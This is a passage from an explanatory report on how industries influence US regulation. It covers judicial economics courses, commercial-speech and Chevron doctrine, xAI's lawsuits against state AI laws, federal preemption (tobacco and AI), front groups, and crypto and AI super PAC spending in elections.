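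The result on agencies is stronger but has its own weaknesses. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended, and some may have signed up because they were turning against regulators anyway. When the researchers allow each judge a separate trend over time, the earlier shift disappears and the effect of the course remains. But the effect on agency votes disappears if the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year. The design can measure only the first few years after the course, and it can't show how judges who didn't attend would have reacted. The Center also kept sending its graduates material and invitations, so the estimates may reflect more than the two weeks of teaching.

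Ash and colleagues also roughly estimate how much the course contributed to the rise in conservative voting. In a sample of cases that other scholars had coded by hand, the chance of a conservative vote rose by 20 percentage points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The lowest estimate is that attending the course raised a judge's chance of voting conservatively in economic cases by 5 points. About 40 percent of appeals judges attended, so the course would account for 2 points, or a tenth of the rise. This calculation relies on an imprecise estimate and applies an effect on economic cases to all cases, so it shows little more than that a fairly cheap course could matter.

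### Was the course influence or education?

Friedman taught on the course, but so did the more liberal Paul Samuelson and Orley Ashenfelter. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later one of the Supreme Court's leading liberals, praised it for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". The course taught only mainstream economics. Ash and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, which found that litigants were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of trained judges, as one would expect if the judges had learned something useful.

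The range of names is less reassuring given what each person taught. According to a former director, Samuelson usually talked about personal investments, and Ashenfelter explained how weather predicts the price of wine, followed by a tasting. George Priest, who regularly taught on the course, said that Manne did not provide much balance and that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous".

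Manne's course both educated the judges and influenced them. The sponsors could get what they wanted even if the teachers believed everything they taught and the judges learned real economics, because the sponsors had chosen the subject. Industrial selection works the same way in science. After the course, the judges used more economic concepts but no more statistical language, which suggests that they learned a way of reasoning about regulation but did not get better at checking evidence about it.

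### Companies as speakers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech from government restriction, but for much of the twentieth century it did not protect advertising. That changed in 1976, when a consumer group won a case against Virginia's ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. Lawyers from an organisation founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader represented the group and argued that buyers had a right to the information.

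Companies soon made more use of the doctrine than consumers did. In 1978 Lewis Powell, by then a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, which let companies spend money to influence votes on ballot measures. In 1980 he wrote the test that courts still use for limits on commercial speech (roughly, advertising). A government that restricts truthful advertising of a lawful product must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly serve that interest and go no further than necessary. The Court used this test in 2001 to strike down Massachusetts limits on outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco. In 2011 it struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for use in marketing, and treated the trade in data as speech.

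Other justices had to agree with Powell, and a consumer group had opened the way for these opinions, so the opinions did not simply carry out his memorandum. The history is better evidence that organised interests adopt a useful doctrine than that one of them designed it.

For AI, the most important part of the doctrine concerns laws that make a company disclose something. Since 1985, courts have been lenient when a state requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Elon Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required platforms to report on content moderation, including how their terms of service define hate speech, extremism and misinformation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates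 the First Amendment*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled that the requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

### From Chevron to Loper Bright

A regulator also has to persuade judges that Congress gave it the power it is using. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan decided that a whole factory could count as a single source of pollution. A company could then replace one piece of equipment without meeting the strictest standards, provided the factory's total emissions did not rise. An environmental group sued, and in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) the Supreme Court sided with the agency and Chevron, an oil company.

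Under the Chevron doctrine, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If not, the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges would have preferred another. Many conservatives welcomed the doctrine at first because it kept liberal judges from blocking Reagan's appointees. They turned against it as later administrations used unclear statutes to regulate more.

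The case that ended Chevron followed Horowitz's advice closely. Its plaintiffs were herring fishermen who objected to a rule that could make them pay about $700 a day for government-required observers on their boats. The *New York Times* reported in January 2024 that the lawyers for some of the fishermen worked for an organisation funded by the industrialist Charles Koch. The others were represented by a group founded by Philip Hamburger, a law professor who had published a long attack on agency power in 2014.

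In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six justices overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's expertise, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

Organised lawyers supplied the plaintiffs and the arguments, but the outcome also depended on the Supreme Court itself. The Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, and three of the six justices who overruled it were there because Donald Trump had won that year's presidential election. The change does not always favour industry, because courts also no longer defer to an administration that reads a statute in a new way to loosen a rule.

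Loper Bright matters for AI because most federal statutes are older than the technology, so an agency that applies one to AI will often rely on unclear wording. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used a future AI law as her example of a statute with gaps Congress could not foresee. Companies challenging state laws have instead relied mainly on the First Amendment.

### xAI's suits against the states

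In December 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. California replied that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

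The trial judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for xAI while the case continued. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The article also notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, which weakens the claim that the summaries would reveal secrets.

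The outcome depends largely on whether the judges see a data summary as commercial speech. An amicus brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) argues that they should, and that the category covers more than offers to sell something. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), another brief on California's side, stresses that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. xAI can point to the ruling that Musk's other company won in 2024, but that case concerned definitions of hate speech, and a list of data sources is closer to plain fact.

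A November 2026 decision suggests that the Ninth Circuit will consider each climate disclosure requirement separately. Business groups had challenged California's rules on free-speech grounds. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change.

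xAI sued Colorado in April 2026. The state's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI said the law would force it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views. That same month the Justice Department joined the case as a party. An executive order had set up a task force there to challenge state AI laws. The department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it told companies to avoid unintended disparities between groups but exempted systems meant to increase diversity.

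No court decided whether they were right. Colorado repealed the Act on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October and that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. The repeal followed xAI's lawsuit, but legislators might well have rewritten the Act anyway, since the governor had signed it in 2024 with open misgivings and legislators had already postponed it in 2025.

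The company's third suit, against Minnesota, has gone worst. The state banned technology that generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI says the ban restricts protected speech, and the state says it is narrowly drawn, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The Justice Department again took Musk's side, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law banning* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and five days before it took effect. On 4 September the judge denied an injunction, mainly because of that delay, without discussing whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. The free-speech argument may still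 have merit. Techdirt, a critic of Musk, argues in *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law was not narrowly tailored.

These suits alone do not amount to an influence campaign, because xAI is suing in its own name over laws that apply to its own products. They would look more like one if the company were also paying for legal scholarship on AI and free speech, or funding sympathetic plaintiffs to make the same arguments. Still, a win in the Ninth Circuit would help every developer that wants to resist a disclosure law, whether or not xAI intended this.

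Critics of AI companies also bring cases that could change the law. Lawyers from the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, helped a Florida mother sue Character.AI after her son, who had used its chatbot heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If appeals courts adopted that view, many free-speech challenges to AI laws would become harder to win. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

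## Preemption: moving the decision to another level of government

xAI has had to sue California, Colorado and Minnesota separately, but a single act of Congress could override laws like theirs in all fifty states. Preemption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. Congress can preempt the states because the Constitution ranks federal law above state law. State legislatures can usually do the same to cities and counties.

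### Ceilings, floors and moratoriums

A floor sets a minimum standard and lets lower governments go further, while a ceiling forbids them to go further. A moratorium bars them from acting and puts no rule in place. Suppose one state requires AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year, another requires nothing, and Congress then legislates.

| Action by Congress | Rule in the first state | Rule in the second state |
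|---|---|---|
| None | Audit every year | No audit |
| Floor of one audit every two years | Audit every year | Audit every two years |
| Ceiling of one audit every two years | Audit every two years | Audit every two years |
| Moratorium | No audit | No audit |

The ceiling weakens the rule in the first state and strengthens it in the second. Whether the public gains depends on how strong the national rule is and how many states would have gone beyond it. Moratoriums exist outside AI too. Several states, for example, forbid cities to regulate the toys restaurants give away with children's meals but have no rule of their own, according to *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions*.

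### Why an industry may prefer one forum

Suppose fifty legislatures each consider a strict rule, and an industry can spend $1 million in any of them for a 90 percent chance of defeating the rule there. Fighting in all fifty costs $50 million, and the industry will almost certainly lose at least one, because its chance of winning them all is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half a percent. If Congress takes over the decision, the industry pays once and has a 90 percent chance of winning.

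Cigarette makers also found local governments the hardest to influence. "We could never win at the local level," the former Tobacco Institute lobbyist Victor Crawford said in 1995, in a statement reproduced by ANR, an anti-smoking group. He said the companies preferred a federal law, and failing that a state law. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pressure from constituents matters more in local politics, while lobbying and campaign money matter less. Anti-smoking groups worked through city councils for much the same reason, so choosing a favourable level of government is not evidence of bad faith.

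Uniform rules can also be good policy. In 1990 Congress banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights, replacing restrictions that varied by state. A single flight may cross several states, and the national rule protected passengers and crews in all of them.

### The cigarette label of 1965

In January 1964 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, reported on the dangers of smoking. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed new rules for cigarettes. In June it announced that it would require health warnings on packages and in advertisements.

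The cigarette companies had started preparing within days of the report. *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020) describes internal records in which industry lawyers discussed drafting a law to stop other agencies from requiring warnings. The companies also saw that a label could help them defend against smokers' lawsuits. Earle Clements, a former senator who lobbied for the industry, thought a label was unavoidable and urged the six major manufacturers to ask Congress for one. He expected elected politicians to be easier to lobby than the FTC's appointed commissioners, according to EBSCO.

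Congress passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) the following year. The Act required every package to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" and barred every government body, federal or state, from requiring any other health statement there. It also barred them from requiring a warning in advertisements until 1 July 1969. One stated purpose was to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

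Representative John Moss of California objected that health authorities would be unable to require stronger warnings later. The Surgeon General's *Regulatory Efforts*, a chapter of a 2000 report, supports his concern. In 1967 the FTC recommended a label stating that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases. In 1969 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, but changed the label only to say that smoking was "dangerous". It also barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the 1969 law blocked claims that companies had failed to warn smokers after 1969.

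The industry got most of what its lawyers had discussed in 1964. Smokers might not have seen the FTC's stronger warning anyway, because the 1965 Act expressly left open whether the FTC had the power to issue such a rule, and the companies could have challenged the rule in court.

Federal preemption of tobacco labels did not always weaken protection. In the mid-1980s Massachusetts passed a law requiring warnings on snuff, and 25 other states considered similar laws. Congress overrode the Massachusetts law in 1986 before it took effect, but the federal law that replaced it required three rotating warnings nationwide.

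### State laws against local smoking bans

From the 1980s, the tobacco industry also asked state legislatures to stop cities from restricting smoking. *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999), published in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) bulletin MMWR, reports that 31 states passed preemptive tobacco laws between 1982 and 1996. Eighteen states blocked local rules on smoking in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants. Some laws blocked local rules on sales to minors or marketing, either instead of or as well as rules on smoking.

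Many legislatures combined preemption with weak statewide restrictions, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012). In public, the tobacco industry usually worked through other organisations, which called for a "level playing field" between businesses in different towns. In its internal documents, the industry worried instead that smoke-free laws would make smoking less acceptable and reduce cigarette sales.

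In 2002 Delaware became the first state to repeal a ban on local smoking restrictions, and by 2012 eight others had repealed theirs at least in part. Chakraborty and colleagues counted the localities that passed smoke-free workplace laws between 1999 and 2021. These are the results for seven states that lifted workplace preemption in that period, and for Mississippi, which had preempted local rules only for government offices.

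| State | Preemption ended | Localities acting during preemption | Localities acting after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 2005 | 2 | 27 |
| Louisiana | 2006 | 0 | 21 |
| New Jersey | 2006 | 3 | 1 |
| Nevada | 2006 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhode Island | 2006 | 0 | 0 |
| Iowa | 2008 | 0 | 2 |
| Montana | 2009 | 0 | 2 |
| Mississippi | 2007 | 13 | 55 |

Repealing preemption led to many new local laws in three states but made little difference in the others. Some states adopted a statewide smoke-free law at the same time, which left less for cities to regulate. In a statistical comparison, preemption was associated with significantly fewer localities passing workplace laws. The percentage of localities passing them was also lower, but that difference was not quite significant.

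It is harder to show that preemption exposed more people to smoke. Mowery and colleagues compared states at the end of 2001. States with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances and states without it had 81, but the numbers varied so widely within each group that the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer indoor workers in preemption states had smoke-free workplaces, but that difference fell just short of significance. Smokers in preemption states were significantly less likely to support smoking restrictions.

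Mowery and colleagues suggest that preemption prevents the local debates that change people's minds, so it may affect public attitudes as well as the law. Causation could also run the other way, since states where people tolerated smoking may have been more willing to pass preemption. An Oregon study they cite gives more direct evidence of harm. Oregon let towns keep the strong rules they already had but blocked new ones elsewhere. Non-smoking restaurant and bar workers in towns that couldn't pass new rules had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen than those in towns that kept theirs.

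### From an AI moratorium to a proposed floor

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill exempted laws that apply equally to AI and other things, but it would have replaced other state AI laws with "essentially nothing", the legal researcher Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

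President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and make states with those laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The FTC was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.

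A president can direct agencies and file lawsuits but can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, has made this objection throughout the dispute. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

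The order also called for draft legislation. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework with 27 recommendations, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The framework had no legal force, but it asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI blueprint*. Nearly any regulation imposes some burden, so the reach of such a law would depend on who decided which burdens were undue.

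In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum. His group advertised in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan.

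The scope of the bar depended on how courts would read "specifically regulating". Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law does, regardless of its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law shields from state rules. On that reading, the draft would have overridden Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden chatbot child-safety laws that a company could obey only by retraining its model. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. He worried most about its effect on future laws, which states would want to pass as the risks grew.

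Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the bar on state laws in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The bar would apply only to new duties on developers in the areas the Act itself regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as examples of laws the clause is aimed at. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

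On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic's bill would not. It would also require the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before blocking a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order first and then defend it in court. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

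In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027 (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act would become a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which is difficult if, for example, a state requires more frequent audits but the Act requires more thorough ones. The bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

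An industry with a national lobby does not necessarily win in a national forum. Cigarette makers got preemption from Congress eighteen months after the Surgeon General's report. But in the sixteen months after the Senate's vote on AI, the leading proposal moved from a moratorium to a ceiling on how strict state rules could be, and then towards a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### The patchwork argument

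Supporters of preemption say a "patchwork" of state laws costs too much to follow, lets one state regulate the others, and weakens the United States in its competition with rival countries. The executive order makes all three claims.

Differing state laws can raise costs, especially for start-ups that cannot afford lawyers to study every state's rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. But the number of laws is a poor measure of their cost. A developer would spend $200,000 on a report that ten states all accept, but $2 million if each state required a different one at that price. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. When laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere.

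CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The figure is mostly a forecast of economic growth based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, not a measure of what companies spend on compliance.

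Concern for start-ups is also a weak argument for the FRONTIER Act. The Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would leave in place state rules for businesses that use AI, and small companies are more likely to face conflicting requirements under those rules.

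The spillover objection is stronger for rules on how developers train models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule can change what people in Ohio use, though they had no vote on it. But if companies follow California's rule everywhere, they face one standard in practice, which weakens the complaint about the cost of complying with fifty. Harm also crosses state borders, and a state with no AI developers may still want to protect its residents from models built elsewhere. Spillover alone doesn't make a state law unconstitutional, either. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected.

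Bullock's better argument for national rules is that the federal government has far more expertise and money than any state. Illinois, for example, will require audits of AI companies, but the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards. A federal agency could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but a floor would build the same expertise as a ceiling. Supporters of a ceiling would also have to show that the burdens of the extra state rules outweigh their benefits.

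According to the executive order, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country is to win the AI race. This argument applies to burdensome rules from any government, including a strict national law. It also requires evidence that state laws are slowing developers down. Bullock calls SB 53 a light-touch law and notes that xAI complies with it by publishing a short, general document. The federal government caused a much larger disruption on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The competition argument would be much stronger if a state law delayed the release of a leading model in the same way.

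## Public attention, front groups and election spending

Few voters follow disputes over preemption clauses, and an industry that wants such a clause usually gains from their inattention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has the most influence when an issue has low salience, meaning that voters pay little attention to it. If he is right, an industry can hurt itself by campaigning loudly, because the campaign may draw voters' attention to the issue.

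### Quiet politics

Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many workers can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the rules are technical and the public rarely thinks about them. Politicians had little to gain from mastering the subject, so they deferred to the managers, who knew it best and generally got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes this to the managers' lobbying skill and the politicians' deference, and gives little weight to campaign donations. When a subject angers voters, as executive pay does, politicians can win votes by defying managers, and the managers' expertise matters less.

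Suppose a share *s* of voters choose their candidate on AI policy, and 70 percent of them want stricter rules while 30 percent want looser ones. A candidate who sides with the industry loses a net 0.4*s* of the vote. If the industry's ads add two percentage points to the candidate's vote, the candidate still comes out ahead as long as *s* is below 5 percent. Now suppose the industry doubles its spending and the ads add four points, but news coverage of the money raises *s* to 15 percent. The candidate then loses six points on the issue, for a net loss of two.

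An industry can try to escape this trap by running ads about something else, changing what an attentive public believes, or appearing to have public support.

### Balance and borrowed voices

After 1953, cigarette makers could not keep the question of whether smoking causes cancer out of the news, so they tried to influence how journalists covered it. Their publicists insisted that reporters follow the norm of being fair to both sides of a dispute. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the publicists lobbied the television journalist Edward R. Murrow before he broadcast two programmes on smoking and lung cancer in 1955, in which he presented both sides. If 95 of 100 scientists accept a finding and a reporter quotes one from each side, the quotations may be accurate, but the audience sees an even split.

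*Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles on climate change published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. It found that 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming. Because the study counted only what newspapers printed, an experiment published in 2016 by the psychologist Derek Koehler is better evidence of how balanced coverage affects readers. Koehler told participants how many experts took each side of a question. Those who also read one comment from each side became worse at telling strong expert agreement from weak agreement, even though they could see the numbers.

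A front group is an organisation that looks independent or popular but is run or mainly funded by an interest it does not disclose. In 1993 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller created the National Smokers Alliance with money from Philip Morris, and one of the firm's executives ran it. Paid recruiters signed up smokers in places such as bars and bowling alleys, and the alliance eventually claimed three million members. It urged members to write to officials and complain to businesses that banned smoking.

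Many of the alliance's members were smokers who sincerely opposed smoking bans, but the alliance obscured Philip Morris's role in starting it and choosing its targets. Journalists soon reported that role, though a city councillor who received a letter from a local smoker might not have known about it. In California the alliance encouraged bar owners to resist a statewide ban on smoking in bars, which took effect in 1998. The ban survived, and the alliance closed the following year.

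Broadband companies later paid for a much larger show of public support. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. The largest broadband companies had spent $4.2 million, through a non-profit called Broadband for America, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms that were supposed to offer people rewards such as gift cards for adding their names. Most of the firms instead used the names of people who had never agreed.

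James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though she said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Even more fake comments, about 9.3 million, supported net neutrality under the names of invented people. A 19-year-old college student submitted most of them with automated software. He had no sponsor, so his fraud was not part of an influence campaign in the sense used here.

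The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. The comments probably did not cause the repeal, because the commission's Republican majority already favoured it and said it considered the strength of arguments, not how many people made them. The campaign's organisers aimed only to give the chairman "cover" for a decision he wanted to make. The fake comments on both sides also made it very hard to judge public opinion from the comments.

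### The crypto industry's election model

Cryptocurrency companies found a way to pressure politicians without having to win a public argument. They do this mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). The crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of its money. Fairshake raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections.

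In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. The ads attacked her honesty and did not mention cryptocurrency. Fairshake then spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the committee that oversees banking. Both candidates lost. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

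Such a warning costs less than fighting every opponent. A super PAC with $40 million to spare can attack only one or two senators, but all of them can see the money, and none knows who will be next. The threat depends on legislators believing that the super PAC can beat them, so it has a strong interest in looking unbeatable. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto groups create this impression by spending fairly small sums in races their preferred candidates will win anyway. Most of the candidates endorsed by the advocacy group Stand With Crypto in 2024 were heavy favourites. Fairshake claimed a 91 percent success rate that year.

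The well-known defeats of Porter and Brown are also weak evidence of Fairshake's power. Porter finished third in her primary. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump won by eleven, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate despite Fairshake's ads against him.

Fairshake's 2026 results show that a high success rate can be misleading. A spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side. Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

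### Leading the Future and Public First

In August 2025, supporters of light AI regulation started a super PAC called Leading the Future on the same model. It wants a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, is also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake (Fortune, 2025). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

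A rival network, Public First, began a few months later. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal limits on state laws unless Congress provides adequate protection instead. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Both accept some safeguards, including protection for children, and they differ most over preemption, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Quartz quotes Brockman as saying that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". But a group that prefers national rules could want them to be strict or lax, and a legislator facing millions of dollars in attack ads may not try to find out which.

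Neither network fully shows who is behind it. Some people have treated Leading the Future as OpenAI's group, and Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) listed the company among the donors to one of its super PACs. OpenAI denies this in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that it has given to no super PAC and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. Public First Action doesn't publish its donors, but Anthropic disclosed its own gift and said the money could not go to elections. In the second quarter of 2026, however, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports. Even if that money came from other donors, Anthropic's gift may have covered costs those donors would otherwise have had to pay. Voters who see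 the super PAC's ads learn nothing about AI companies from its name.

The amounts these groups announce are a poor guide to what they spend. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Four months later, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) cited a total of $107 million for all AI-focused political committees. The higher figure may include affiliated non-profits or promised gifts. Leading the Future had told reporters to expect $50 million from the Brockmans, but the second $25 million never came. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a message that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

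### Ads about AI, and ads about anything else

Leading the Future's election ads often avoid the subject of AI, as Fairshake's often avoid cryptocurrency. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the ad did not explicitly mention AI and came closest when it said that Gober supported investment in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

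Other advertising promotes the industry openly. In late 2025 Meta ran television ads about the jobs its data centre had brought to the small town of Altoona, Iowa, and Build American AI, a non-profit connected to Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign for national rules. This kind of advertising is more visible and riskier because it prompts people to think about AI. It does not seem to have won over voters deciding on data centres, who rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

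### The primary of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. He was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Early ads attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, because of its contracts with immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, had co-founded Palantir. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* mentions the suspicion that the donors wanted to make an example of Bores, as Fairshake had of Porter and Brown.

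This time, Public First and other groups that favour stricter rules also spent money, roughly twice as much to support Bores as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. He lost on 23 June to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, who received 39 percent of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

Published spending totals for the race range from about $17 million to more than $29 million, mostly because they cover different groups and dates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives one of the narrower counts.

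| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New Republic | $10 million | Over $7 million | About $17 million | One main committee on each side, by primary day |
| Sledge | – | – | $21.3 million | The two networks |
| Stan | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million | The two networks |
| Fortune | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | All super PACs favouring AI safety, and Leading the Future |
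| WYSU | – | – | Over $29 million | AI and other technology groups |
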